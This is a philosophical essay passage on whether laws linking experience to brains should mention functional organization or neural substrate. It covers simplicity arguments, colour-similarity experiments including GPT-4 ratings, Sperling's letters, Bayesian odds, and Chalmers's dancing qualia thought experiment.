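Chalmers keeps organization and awareness out of the basic laws and uses them only in nonbasic ones. He requires any basic law to yield the coherence principles, which connect experience with awareness, and thinks that if a simple basic law did so, that would be evidence for it.

This answers Schaffer's objection to organization as such, but it does not provide a suitable basic law. Schaffer thinks that basing the law on information would only repeat the problem, because the ways a whole brain integrates information are as far from single bits as the brain's activity is from single particles.

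Appealing to nonbasic laws also helps the substrate view. If organization can appear in a law that isn't fundamental, so can neurons. Saad formulates a biological requirement, on which consciousness requires biological states, at least as a matter of natural law. Such a requirement could be a nonbasic law.

Elsewhere in science, nonbasic laws are sometimes neutral about materials and sometimes not. Gases provide an example of each. The ideal gas law relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of a gas:

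pV = nRT

Here n is the amount of gas and R is a constant that is the same for all gases. The law works well for any gas that is thin enough. At higher densities, physicists can get better results from an equation that Johannes van der Waals proposed in 1873:

(p + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant a corrects for the attraction between molecules, and b for the space they take up. Both have different values for different gases, so to use the equation we have to know which gas is in the container.

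For one mole of gas in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar, whatever the gas. Van der Waals's equation gives about 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide and 25.5 bar for helium, and its figure for carbon dioxide is much closer to the true pressure. The ideal gas law is simpler but less accurate, and the difference between the gases doesn't require any extra basic laws of physics.

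A biological clause could add just as little complexity. If a basic law about some field happened to give experience in neurons but not in chips, "only in neurons" would be a rough summary of the law's results and would not make the law itself more complex.

Requiring the defender of neurons to derive the biological clause from basic laws before we take it seriously would be asking a lot, because such derivations are rare even for well-established laws. Loewer (2019), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, gives the example of the Hardy–Weinberg law in genetics, which predicts how often different combinations of two versions of a gene will occur in a large population that mates at random. If the versions make up 70 and 30 percent of the total, 49 percent of individuals will have two copies of the more common version, 9 percent two copies of the rarer one, and 42 percent one of each. Most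 biologists think that organisms consist entirely of particles that obey the laws of physics, but according to Loewer, nobody has any idea how those laws make the Hardy–Weinberg law true.

The example also gives Chalmers some support. The arithmetic of the Hardy–Weinberg law depends on how organisms pass on genes, not on what genes are made of, so it would also work for organisms with some other genetic material. A nonbasic law can therefore ignore materials and still be a good law. We still need to know whether the physical details make a difference, and we can't learn that by comparing the lengths of the nonbasic laws.

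Chalmers might answer that a field law would not yield the coherence principles. But such a law could yield the match between experience and awareness in human beings, if the right field always accompanied awareness in human brains. Rejecting the law because it doesn't also yield the match in silicon isomorphs would assume what the simplicity argument was meant to support.

A comparison of complete theories could still favour organization. Suppose one theorist had a short basic law implying that all isomorphs have the same experiences, and another could explain human experience only with a longer law about fields. The shorter law would be more likely to be true, but nobody has found either law.

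### Simplicity and generality

A law is not simpler just because it covers more cases. The organization-keyed law may seem better because it applies to brains, chips and beer cans, while a law about neurons seems to leave cases out. But "Everything has experience" is shorter than either law and attributes experience to more things. "Nothing has experience" is just as short and just as general, and everyone knows from their own case that it is false.

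Covering more cases can also make a claim *less* likely to be true. Compare these two claims:

- Whatever is aware has experience.
- Whatever is both aware and neural has experience.

The claim that everything aware has experience implies that every aware thing with neurons has experience, so it can't be more probable than that narrower claim. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident in the narrower claim and thinks that, if it is true, there is a 60 percent chance that all other aware things have experience too. They should then be 54 percent confident that everything aware has experience.

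This doesn't favour the substrate-keyed law, which adds to the claim about neural things that nothing *without* neurons has experience. That addition is also risky. The person in the example could instead accept only the claim about neural things and leave the rest open. To accept either law, they need a reason to think that its extra claim is true.

Lewis's theory rewards strength, but only among true systems, so a system gets credit for what it implies about silicon only if that is correct. If silicon isomorphs exist somewhere and feel nothing, the law linking consciousness to organization is false and therefore excluded, however short it is.

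On Lewis's theory, simplicity might decide the matter if nothing without neurons is ever aware. "Experience exactly when aware" and "experience exactly when aware and neural" would then both be true of everything that ever exists. If the shorter one also belonged to the best system, it would be a law because it was part of the best summary of what happens, and a silicon isomorph, had there been one, would have been conscious. But someone who wants to know whether a silicon isomorph would feel anything is unlikely to accept that the answer depends on which summary is shorter. Chalmers instead treats simplicity as evidence about what the laws are. That evidence is weak for nonbasic laws, since the known ones include both the simple Hardy–Weinberg law and van der Waals's equation, which needs tables of constants.

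## What the structural match does and does not show

Because simplicity is weak evidence about nonbasic laws, much of Chalmers's case depends on the match between experience and awareness. But neural activity also has a structure, and a law linking neurons to experience could give experience that same structure. Such a law would predict the same match in human beings.

### How a law about neurons could predict the match

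Suppose that two groups of neurons respond to colour, with these average firing rates in spikes per second:

| Colour seen | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | 10 | 2 |
| Orange | 8 | 4 |
| Turquoise | 1 | 11 |

We can plot each colour as a point on a graph, with one group's firing rate on each axis. Scarlet is then 2.8 units from orange and 12.7 units from turquoise. Suppose it is a law that the further apart two patterns of firing in living neurons are, the more the resulting experiences differ. Then scarlet will look more like orange than like turquoise. If the same firing rates also guide what the person says and does, the person will report that similarity, and the structure of their experience will match the structure of their awareness.

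The law still depends on the substrate. A silicon chip could have voltages with exactly the same distances between them, but under the law it would have no experience.

The match does count against laws that ignore structure. With five hues in a circle, only one in twelve possible pairings of states with experiences keeps neighbours together. Suppose someone is 40 percent confident in a structure-preserving law keyed to organization, 40 percent confident in one keyed to neurons, and 20 percent confident that the pairing is random. They then learn that the neighbours match.

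| Hypothesis | Confidence before | Chance of a match | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization-keyed law, preserves structure | 40% | 1 | 49% |
| Neural law, preserves structure | 40% | 1 | 49% |
| Random pairing | 20% | 1/12 | 2% |

This person should now be almost certain that the law preserves structure, but they have learned nothing about whether it mentions neurons. Whatever the starting figures, the match would not favour one of the first two laws over the other, because both predict it with certainty.

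Chalmers can fairly reply that this prediction would be the same without the words "in living neurons", but that is the X-factor argument again. That argument depends on simplicity, and the structural match does not strengthen it.

### Colour in the visual cortex

In the made-up example, similar colours cause similar firing. Whether this is true of a real brain depends on which part we look at.

Brouwer and Heeger (2009), in *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, showed five people eight hues, evenly spaced around a colour circle and equally light. Each hue appeared for a second and a half as a pattern of slowly drifting rings, while the participants did an unrelated letter-detection task at the centre of the screen. Brouwer and Heeger recorded activity throughout the visual cortex with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes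 in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels.

Brouwer and Heeger then trained a program to use the pattern across the voxels to identify which hue a person was looking at. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. When they combined the data from all five people, the program was right 93 percent of the time using V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, but only 32 percent using MT+, an area that responds strongly to motion.

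Brouwer and Heeger also asked which hues produced similar patterns. In two later areas, V4 and VO1, hues that look alike produced the most similar patterns, so the eight hues formed a rough circle. The V1 patterns did not form this circle, even though V1 was the best area for telling the hues apart. In a further test, they removed one hue from the training data and had a second program, based on a model of how neurons respond to colour, identify it. With V1 data, the program's accuracy fell from 81 percent for familiar hues to 45 percent for new ones. With V4 data, it did almost as well on new hues as on familiar ones.

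So neural activity does have the kind of structure that a neural law would need, but only in some places. A law that carried V1's structure into experience would give the wrong similarities, while a law about V4 might give the right ones. (Brouwer and Heeger took the similarities from a standard colour space that approximates how people perceive colour, so they weren't testing each participant's own judgments.)

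This may give organization a slight advantage. Brouwer and Heeger could decode colour well from five areas, and two of those areas had the right structure. Someone who expected the law to mention one of the five, but didn't know which, would have given a match only a two in five chance. Chalmers's principle predicted a match outright. But Chalmers also had some freedom, since he adjusted his definition of awareness until it fitted experience. And a neural law could mention a type of activity that V4 has and V1 lacks, if someone found one, instead of naming an area.

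### Comparing people without using colour names

Experiments on colour similarity usually assume that a red light gives everyone the same experience. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, wanted a comparison that didn't assume this. Two of the group, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and Masafumi Oizumi, study the relations among a person's experiences, which they call "qualia structures".

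They collected similarity ratings online for 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with colour blindness, mostly red–green. There are 4,371 pairs of colours, counting each colour paired with itself, and no participant rated more than 162. The researchers therefore pooled ratings from groups of 128 people to estimate how different each pair looked to each group.

They then removed the colour labels and tried to match one group's colours with another's. A small example shows how this can work. Suppose one group rates three colours, A, B and C, and another rates X, Y and Z, where a higher number means a greater difference:

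| First group | Difference | Second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | X and Y | 4 |
| B and C | 4 | Y and Z | 1 |
| A and C | 6 | X and Z | 6 |

If we match A with X, B with Y and C with Z, two of the three differences are off by 3. If we instead match A with Z, B with Y and C with X, all three agree. We can find this out without knowing what any of the colours are.

Trying every possible match for 93 colours would take far too long. Kawakita and colleagues used a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which looks for the match that minimizes this sum:

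Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Dᵢⱼ is the difference between colours i and j for the first group, and D′ₖₗ is the difference between colours k and l for the second. Γᵢₖ is roughly the probability that the first group's colour i corresponds to the second group's colour k. The sum is small when pairs that look similar to one group correspond to pairs that look similar to the other.

The researchers repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups for each kind of comparison. They put the labels back only at the end, to see how often a colour had matched itself.

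| Groups compared | Colour matched itself | Colour among the five likeliest matches |
|---|---|---|
| Typical vision with typical vision | 51% | 94% |
| Colour blindness with colour blindness | 57% | 95% |
| Typical vision with colour blindness | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The low figures in the third row were not obvious in advance. In one of these comparisons, the two groups' tables of differences agreed considerably, with a correlation of 0.66. But reds and greens look much more alike to people with red–green colour blindness, and that was probably enough to make the match fail.

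The results also bear on inverted spectra. If the 93 colours had been as symmetrical as five evenly spaced hues on a circle, several different matches would have been equally good, and the method couldn't have identified the right one. Human colour space seems to be asymmetrical enough for the relations among colours to identify most of them, at least roughly.

A successful match doesn't show that two groups have the same experiences. The tables contain ratings of coloured patches, and two people could give the same ratings even if their experiences were quite different, as long as those experiences stood in the same relations to each other. Kawakita and colleagues treat a match as necessary for having the same experiences, and say that other conditions may also have to hold. Oizumi adds, in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025), that the team cannot say anything about differences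 between individuals because it only compared groups. The team estimates that comparing individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person.

None of this helps us choose between laws about organization and laws about neurons. People with typical vision process colour in the same way and have the same kind of brain. People with colour blindness differ in their cone cells, and therefore in the colour information they can use, so both kinds of law predict that their experiences will have a different structure.

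### Language models and other brains

Members of the same group had already tried the method on language models. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), they asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same 93 colours on a scale from 0 to 7. The models did not see the colours and were given only their hex codes, the six-character labels that web designers use. The researchers also included two standard formulas for colour distance as a baseline.

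| Compared with people with typical vision | Correlation | Colour matched itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB colour formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB colour formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |

GPT-4's 91.4 percent, though higher than the 51 percent for two groups of people, doesn't show that GPT-4 is more like people than people are like one another. GPT-4 was compared with data from all 426 participants with typical vision, which contained less noise than the data from groups of 128.

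GPT-4 could have learned these similarities from what people have written about colour, as well as from images, so we would expect its ratings whether or not it has any experience. Schwitzgebel and Pober distrust humanlike text for the same reason. Kawakita and colleagues use the result as a warning and explicitly decline to claim that language models are conscious. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, also argues that the match doesn't imply that such models experience colour.

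Allen also objects that if red looks different to two people, its relation to every other colour might differ too, yet the overall structure could be the same for both. On his view, the research can show that the structures are alike without showing that the colours look the same to both people.

Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance applies to functional isomorphs, and GPT-4 isn't organized like a human brain, so it isn't a counterexample. Its ratings also don't show that it has awareness with the structure of human colour awareness, because the researchers had no access to its internal states and could not tell whether it represents colours as people do.

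Other researchers compare internal states directly. *Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia* (2025) compares human brains and AI models using nine colours. For each pair of colours, the researchers calculated how similar the responses were across the most active voxels of a brain, or across the most active units of a model. This gave a nine-by-nine table for each system, and they measured how well the tables agreed.

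The calculation does not depend on whether the responses came from tissue or from a computer, so if the tables agree, a brain and a machine share a structure. But the method would leave out the material even if it mattered a great deal to experience, so agreement between the tables doesn't show that the material is irrelevant.

Brains also resemble one another in this way. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) learned to match different people's brain responses to images using only the relations within each person's data. Given one person's response to an image, the method found the other person's response to the same image almost every time for one pair of people, but it did worse for some other pairs. On average, two people's tables of differences had a correlation of 0.63.

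Human brains are alike in more than structure. *Does My Red Look Like Your Red?* (Puiu, 2025) reports research by neuroscientists Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels on how similarly people's brains process colour. According to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*, the researchers could use other people's data to predict, better than chance, which colour a voxel in someone's brain would respond to most strongly. In some areas, for example, voxels that handle the centre of the visual field responded more to yellow, while voxels that handle the edges responded more to red or green.

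This likeness concerns where activity occurs in the tissue. A silicon isomorph might copy all the relations between responses while having its parts in different places. A defender of a law that mentions substrate can therefore point out that when two people seem to have the same experiences, their brains share many physical features that an isomorph could lack. The evidence from humans doesn't show which of these features matter for experience.

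### Whether the method guarantees the match

A more basic worry about using experiments like these to support structural coherence is that researchers learn about experience from what people report. Information that a person can directly report is part of awareness by definition, so any difference that shows up in a report must also be present in awareness.

Suppose Kawakita and colleagues ran their experiment on zombies, which have no experiences but are physically identical to people and so would give the same ratings. The zombies' colours would also match across groups 51 percent of the time. If the experiment would come out the same way without any experience, its results can't show that experience and awareness match.

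The problem remains even when experiments don't rely on words. *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children* (2025) presents a task in which children see two colours and choose one of four levels of similarity, without describing anything. In Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), the lead researcher, Yusuke Moriguchi, calls it a new way to study conscious experience in young children. The task makes it less likely that differences in vocabulary will distort the results. But a child's choice is still behaviour, and it depends on information that is available to guide behaviour.

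Ratings can also reflect things other than experience. Kawakita and colleagues allow that people may partly be reporting what they know about colours, such as which ones have similar names, and regard their own estimates as approximations.

Chalmers's reply relies on what each of us can tell from our own case. I know that orange looks more like red than like blue by seeing the colours, without having to listen to what I say about them. I can also use this information, for instance to sort a pile of socks. My experience and my abilities are different things, and in my own case I can tell that they match. Other people can do the same in theirs. On this view, people already have a reason to believe in the match, and experiments only fill in the details.

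We can describe a case in which the structural match would fail, which is a good reply to the charge that it is true by definition. If a person's experience were a random jumble while they sorted socks as usual, they would still have awareness by Chalmers's definition, but its structure would not match that of their experience. Nobody's experience seems to be jumbled in this way.

The reply is limited because noticing an experience itself makes information available. If some experiences occurred without awareness, the person who had them could not notice or report them, so looking inward would never reveal them. A person's own case is therefore better evidence that experience matches awareness when both are present than that experience never occurs without awareness.

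I also can't tell by introspection whether my experience of the socks depends on colour awareness or on activity in my visual cortex, since I have both at once.

### Sperling's letters

One experiment has persuaded some philosophers that people sometimes experience more than they can report. In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* (1960), the psychologist George Sperling flashed twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. When he asked people to report as many as they could, they usually managed only four or five. Yet many said that they had seen all the letters, and that the letters had faded before they could finish.

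Sperling then played a high, middle or low tone just after the letters disappeared, to tell people whether to report the top, middle or bottom row. They got about three of the row's four letters right, or 76 percent. Since they didn't know beforehand which row he would ask for, they must have had about as much information about the other two. So just after the flash, they had information about 0.76 × 12, or roughly nine, of the letters. If Sperling waited a second before playing the tone, most of this advantage disappeared.

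Block argues that people in this experiment consciously see all or almost all of the letters, though the systems that control report can hold only about four. If so, experience has more detail than a person can access. He thinks this experience depends on activity in the brain's visual areas, and that this activity need not reach those systems.

Chalmers answered an earlier version of Block's argument in 1997 by distinguishing information that is available from information that a person actually accesses. Each row is available just after the flash, because the person could report it if the tone for that row sounded, but reporting one row leaves no time to report another. Similarly, someone with five pounds can buy any one of three five-pound sandwiches, but not all three. If awareness requires only availability, it includes about nine letters and still matches experience.

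It is hard to say what makes information available. People with blindsight, like Sperling's participants, can use information when an experimenter prompts them, but Chalmers doesn't count that information as directly available in blindsight, so he needs a difference between the two prompts. One plausible difference is that the tone only tells Sperling's participants which letters to report. They can then name the letters, write them down or look for a word in them. People with blindsight have to guess from a list somebody else gives them.

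Others doubt that people see so many letters in detail. In an experiment published in 2009, Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider asked people to report one row of letters, and replaced some letters outside that row with rotated or mirror-image ones. People often took these for ordinary letters. They may therefore have had a general impression of a grid full of letters, and clear experiences of only a few.

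If Block is right that experience goes beyond awareness, Chalmers's principle of structural coherence is false as stated, because the structure of experience would follow the brief visual store rather than what a person can use. But the correct law could then mention the store's functional organization instead of awareness, without mentioning neurons. A silicon isomorph of the brain would have a store with the same organization, and it would hold the same nine letters for the same fraction of a second. Sperling's experiment is therefore relevant to which organization goes with experience, but it leaves open whether the material also matters.

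### Colours, tastes and smells

So far, most of the evidence concerns colour, which is unusually easy to put in order. In *Flavors, Colors, and God* (1987), Robert Adams raises a doubt about the other senses. Newton's law of gravitation can cover countless cases in one line because masses, distances and forces are all quantities. To write a similar law for experience, we would need to order experiences in a way that we could use in a formula. Colours have such an order, but it doesn't tell us where to put the taste of an onion or the smell of smoke.

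Noa Latham develops a similar doubt about Chalmers's hopes for simple laws in *Chalmers on the Addition of Consciousness to the Physical World* (2000). Schaffer says he builds on Latham, among others, but Schaffer's own objection concerns the physical side of the law. Adams's doubt is about the experiences, since even if we started from a perfectly natural physical quantity, we might have no formula for getting from it to the taste of an onion.

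One answer is a separate law for each sense. This would be far better than an enormous list of brain states and experiences. But it would make the theory longer, and we would still have to explain why the law for light gives colours and the law for sound waves gives sounds.

Structure alone may not settle which states go with which experiences. Musical notes form a circle in one respect, because going up the scale brings us back to the same note an octave higher. Suppose we choose five notes around this circle and five hues around the colour circle. There are ten ways to pair the states for hues with hue experiences that keep neighbours together, and ten ways to do the same for notes, which makes 10 × 10 = 100 combinations. Another 100 combinations pair the states for hues with note experiences and the states for notes with hue experiences, so that a person would hear notes when looking at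 colours.

Real colours and sounds have much more structure than this, and the differences between them might rule out the exchange. Kawakita and colleagues suggest collecting similarity ratings across the senses as well as within them. Someone might find a musical note more like yellow than brown, but more like other notes than like any colour. With enough of these ratings, every experience would have a place in a single structure.

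That would partly answer Adams, because it would give us one ordering for colours, tastes and smells. But the ordering would come from human ratings, and it would tell us only how far the taste of an onion is from other experiences. To get from a brain state to the taste itself, we would still need to know which place in the structure has which quality. If the structure had no symmetries, it might prevent any two human experiences from trading places, but it would not rule out experiences unlike any of ours that stood in the same relations.

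Adams's doubt applies equally to laws about organization and laws about substrate. If no formula leads from a brain's organization to the taste of an onion, none seems more likely to lead there from the brain's electromagnetic field. But the doubt weakens the hope that the basic laws are short and simple, and Chalmers's main objection to a clause about neurons depends on that hope. If the laws already have to include a long table of basic qualities, adding one more clause matters less.

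Adams concludes that God is a better explanation than science for why brain states go with the experiences they do. One can share his doubt about a single ordering without accepting that conclusion.

### Why simple laws need not give fitting matches

In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett argue that experiences go with physical states in "strikingly fortunate ways". For example, people who burn their hands usually feel pain and pull away, and pain is a good reason to pull away. And when people say they are in pain, they usually are.

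If dualism is true, the structural match could have failed to hold. Under different laws linking matter to consciousness, people might have felt pleasure when they burned their hands. Physics would still make them pull away and cry "That hurts!", but the feeling would give them no reason to do either. Or everyone might have experienced only the same faint hum throughout their lives, while talking about sunsets and toothache as they do now.

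The law for the hum, "Whatever is aware hears a faint hum," would be very simple. It mentions only awareness, so it is organization-keyed, and it is much shorter than any law that assigns different experiences to different states. Everyone can tell from their own case that it is false, but it shows that simplicity doesn't explain the match. If we had to guess the laws before having any experiences, with only simplicity to guide us, we would probably expect something like the hum.

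Structural coherence excludes the hum, because a single unchanging experience can't mirror the structure of awareness. But it is less clear that it excludes the exchange of pain and pleasure. Suppose we rank five states from a bad burn to a delicious meal:

| State | Actual experience | Exchanged experience |
|---|---|---|
| Bad burn | Strong pain | Strong pleasure |
| Slight burn | Mild pain | Mild pleasure |
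| Neither | Neutral | Neutral |
| Decent meal | Mild pleasure | Mild pain |
| Delicious meal | Strong pleasure | Strong pain |

Exchanging pain and pleasure keeps similar experiences close together and strong experiences strong. Chalmers could object that pain and pleasure differ in other ways, or that the structure should include how an experience relates to what a person wants and does. But the feeling of pain makes it *reasonable* to pull away. That connection is not a similarity, like the one between orange and red, so a list of distances between experiences doesn't include it.

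Natural selection can explain why animals pull away from a burn, but it doesn't explain why their feelings fit this behaviour. Animals survive because they pull away, and on Chalmers's view physics can explain all of their behaviour. An animal that enjoyed being burned would survive equally well if it still pulled away. The psychophysical laws determine how a burn feels, and evolution didn't select those laws.

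Cutter and Crummett take the fit as evidence for God, who would have a reason to choose laws that produce it. A physicalist who identifies pain with a state that makes animals avoid injury can say instead that the exchange was never possible. A naturalistic dualist who accepts neither explanation can build the fit into the laws, or treat it as a lucky consequence of laws we haven't found yet. Chalmers's suggestion that the same information has both a physical side and an experiential side would explain why the two sides have the same structure, but not why the information that a hand is burning should hurt.

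A law about neurons has the same problem. "Neural activity gives a faint hum" is as simple as the law about awareness, and a neural law could also swap pain and pleasure. Whichever kind of law a dualist prefers, a fitting match is a separate requirement from simplicity.

Once we require a fitting match, we can't reject a law just because a shorter one is available, since the law for the hum is shorter than any law that gives such a match. Chalmers can say that the extra detail in his laws is worth having because it explains experiences that people really have, while a clause about neurons explains none of them. A defender of that clause will answer that its purpose is to specify which other systems have experiences at all, not to explain the experiences of human beings, all of whom have neurons.

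## Whether any evidence could separate the rival laws

A clause about neurons is supposed to specify which systems besides human beings have experiences, so we would like to test it on something that isn't human. Ideally we would change the material and keep everything else the same, as the MICROSCOPE team did with platinum and titanium. We would need a system with the organization of a conscious brain but no neurons, and a way to tell whether it had experiences.

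| | Made of neurons | Not made of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Has the organization of a conscious brain | Awake people, who have experiences | A silicon isomorph, which nobody has built |
| Lacks that organization | People under deep anaesthesia, who seem to have none | Rocks and toasters, which presumably have none |

People under anaesthesia still have neurons, so neurons alone don't seem to be enough for experience. To find out whether they are necessary, we would need the silicon isomorph. This is a confound, meaning that two possible causes always occur together in the data, so we can't tell which one matters.

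More research on human brains won't separate the role of organization from that of substrate. Saad points out that even if experience correlated perfectly with some neural state in humans, it might correlate perfectly with a functional state too. For example, one version of global workspace theory defines the workspace purely by what it does, while another requires it to consist of neurons. Any experiment on humans that supports one version supports the other equally well.

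### Odds that stay the same

Suppose someone thinks that the organization-keyed law is simpler and for that reason gives it odds of 3 to 2 against the substrate-keyed law. If we ignore all other possibilities, that is a confidence of 60 percent against 40. The rule for updating odds is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under the first law ÷ probability of the evidence under the second law)

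Now they learn that another awake person has experiences. Both laws predicted this with certainty, so the new odds are 3/2 × 1/1, which is still 3 to 2. Learning the same thing about all eight billion people would also leave the odds at 3 to 2.

Someone else may think that a law about a basic physical quantity is more natural, and start at odds of 2 to 3. The evidence won't change those odds either. These two people could agree about every human being who ever lived and still disagree about silicon as much as they did at the start, even though shared evidence often brings people with different starting points closer together. Their disagreement comes entirely from what they thought before they looked at the evidence, including how much weight they gave to simplicity.

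If a device gave a positive result for 95 percent of conscious systems and 5 percent of nonconscious ones, a single positive result from a silicon isomorph would multiply the odds in favour of the organizational law by 19, from 3:2 to 57:2. But an isomorph's reports and other behaviour are equally likely under both laws, so a device that relied on them would leave the odds unchanged.

### When simplicity is evidence

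We sometimes know why a simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true, or at least to predict well. One such case is when it makes the evidence more probable. Suppose two students misspell a name in the same unusual way, and each had a 1 in 100 chance of making that mistake. The chance that both made it independently is 1 in 10,000. If one copied from the other, the chance is 1 in 100. The explanation with one mistake is simpler than the explanation with two, and it also makes the evidence a hundred times more likely.

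In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block reports the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that we attribute minds to other people by this kind of common-cause reasoning. Other people behave much as I do, which would be less surprising if our behavior had similar causes. Block adds that evidence of different causes weakens the inference. We would have such evidence about a silicon isomorph, because we would know that it had chips where we have neurons.

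Curve-fitting is another case where we understand why simplicity helps. Suppose a spring stretches exactly two centimetres for each weight we hang from it, but our ruler is slightly unreliable. With one, two, three and four weights we measure 2.3, 3.6, 6.5 and 7.8 centimetres. No straight line goes through all four points, but a cubic curve does, because its equation has four numbers that we can adjust. For five weights, the best-fitting straight line predicts a stretch of 9.9 centimetres and the cubic predicts 4.3. The true figure is 10. The cubic predicts worse because it fits the errors in our measurements as well as the behaviour of the spring.

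The extra numbers in the cubic improve its fit by following errors in the data, but a clause about neurons doesn't improve the fit to human data, since both laws fit those data equally well. The statistical case for simpler curves also concerns new data of the same kind as the old, such as more measurements of the same spring. Both laws make the same predictions for new data about human beings and differ only about systems unlike any in the data.

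Simplicity can therefore affect the choice between these laws only through the starting odds. It could still deserve some weight there, since we all reject countless complicated hypotheses that fit the evidence, and science would be impossible if we didn't. But to defend odds of 3 to 2 over 2 to 3, we might want to know how often regularities observed in one material turned out to hold in others. The count would include successes like action and reaction, and failures like tarnishing, which happens only to some metals. Nobody has made such a count, and the result would depend heavily on which regularities we included.

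### A switch in the brain

Another argument from Chalmers seems to give independent support to organizational invariance. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) starts by supposing that the material does matter, so that where a person has a red experience, their silicon isomorph has a blue one. We could turn the person into the isomorph in ten stages, each replacing a tenth of the brain with chips that do the same job. Red and blue are so different that at least one stage must change the experience enough for someone to notice if they had both the experience before it and the one after.

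Surgeons now install the silicon circuit from that stage next to the neurons it copies, with a switch that determines which of the two is connected to the rest of the brain. The person looks at a red apple while someone flips the switch back and forth. By hypothesis, their experience changes each time. But their organization stays the same, so they go on talking about the apple and never judge that their experience has changed. Chalmers calls this "dancing qualia".

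Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a rational person could pay full attention and still miss such a change in their experience. He concludes that the material makes no difference, and he uses the same reasoning against the idea that silicon gives no experience at all. He replaces only a tenth of the brain at a time because switching half might create a new person, who wouldn't be expected to notice a change.

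The argument assumes that people can notice significant changes in their experience. This is close to structural coherence applied over time, with a change in experience accompanied by a change in the information a person can use. We believe the premise because we notice such changes ourselves, but everyone who has ever noticed one had a brain made of neurons. The confound therefore affects this premise too, since we would have the same evidence if people could notice changes only while their neurons stayed in place.

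A defender of a law that mentions substrate can answer that the person with the switch would be wrong about their experience, because flipping it changes the experience but nothing that would let them detect the change. Chalmers considers people who are blind but insist that they can see, and replies that their reasoning is impaired, whereas his subject's is not. The defender can agree and say that there is more than one way to be wrong about one's own experience. Nobody has studied people with this kind of switch, so we don't know how reliable they would be.

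Searle answers by imagining a patient who realizes, as the chips go in, that they are going blind, but hears their own voice say "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers objects that nothing in the patient's brain could produce this realization. The remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done anyway, and Searle surely doesn't think the chips are producing the new belief. This is a good objection, so the defender does better to say that the patient wouldn't realize anything.

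In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima say that Chalmers's argument equivocates by using words such as "notice" in two senses. To notice a change can mean to judge that something has changed. In that sense the person certainly won't notice, because such judgments depend on organization. But "notice" can also mean having one experience followed by a different one, and in that sense the person does notice, although they can't report it or act on it. The scenario sounds most absurd if we confuse the two senses.

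The argument still has some force. If a law that mentions substrate is true, and the switch is possible, then a change in experience can go unnoticed by someone who is paying attention. So if we grant that the switch is possible, we can't consistently give the law a higher probability than we give to unnoticed changes of this kind. Someone who gives the law a 40 percent chance and unnoticed changes a 10 percent chance has to revise at least one of these figures, but the argument doesn't determine which. Chalmers would lower the first to 10 percent or less, and a defender of the law would raise the second to at least 40.

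The switch is harder to accept than ordinary cases of inverted qualia. If two people have inverted colour experiences, neither has to be mistaken, since each may be right about which colours look alike and when their own experience changes. With the switch, a single person is mistaken about whether their own experience has just changed.

Chalmers adds that the molecules in our brains move and change all the time without affecting what the brain does. If experience depended on these molecular details, our own experiences might be switching back and forth right now without our noticing. He sees no principled reason why replacing neurons with silicon should change experience if changes in the molecules do not.

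A law about a physical quantity could supply such a reason. Replacing one electron in an object with another leaves the object's charge the same, but replacing an electron with a neutron changes it. A law about a quantity Q would likewise determine which changes mattered to experience. But a defender of this reply must either predict that Q stays roughly steady in ordinary brains whenever experience seems steady, or accept that our experiences often change without our noticing.

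### Block's android

Block doubts that we have any rational ground for an opinion about whether a system that acts like us but has a very different physical make-up is conscious. His example is Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. In one episode, a court has to decide whether someone may switch Data off and take him apart without knowing how to put him back together.

Block supposes that Data is like us in every way that common sense would recognize, so pain makes him moan and he gives the usual answers about which colours are similar. But his brain is made of etched silicon and shares no relevant physical features with ours, except those that ordinary objects such as toasters also have. Data is not a functional isomorph in Chalmers's sense, because he only has to match what people ordinarily know about how minds work, not the detailed organization of a brain.

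Block grants that Data's behaviour gives us some reason to think Data is conscious, but he thinks further discoveries could cancel this reason even if we were right about the behaviour. Suppose we found that whenever Data acted as if he were in pain, the process in his brain was of the kind that regulates the pituitary gland in ours. We have no experience of that process, so we would have less reason to think that Data was in pain. Block therefore stipulates that Data has no processes of this kind.

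Block argues that once he has removed such clues, we have no rational ground for belief and no idea what one would be like. He means a ground strong enough for knowledge, though weaker than certainty. Data's silicon brain is not a ground for thinking he lacks experience, and his behaviour is no longer a ground for thinking he has it. This goes further than saying we lack evidence, since scientists often lack evidence but know roughly what to look for.

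One objection is that similar behaviour should have similar causes, so if experience helps to cause our behaviour, it should help to cause Data's too. Block replies by describing two computers that carry out the same computations, one using electricity and the other using a fluid. The fluid makes the second computer work, but we can't infer from this that the first one contains fluid.

Another philosopher, Brian McLaughlin, thinks we should conclude that Data is not conscious. He compares a human baby with a robot that behaves in the same way. We are confident that the baby has experiences, even though it functions very differently from an adult, because its body is like ours. We are also confident that a paralysed person with Alzheimer's disease, who functions very differently from us, has experiences. The robot's behaviour gives us little reason to think that it has them.

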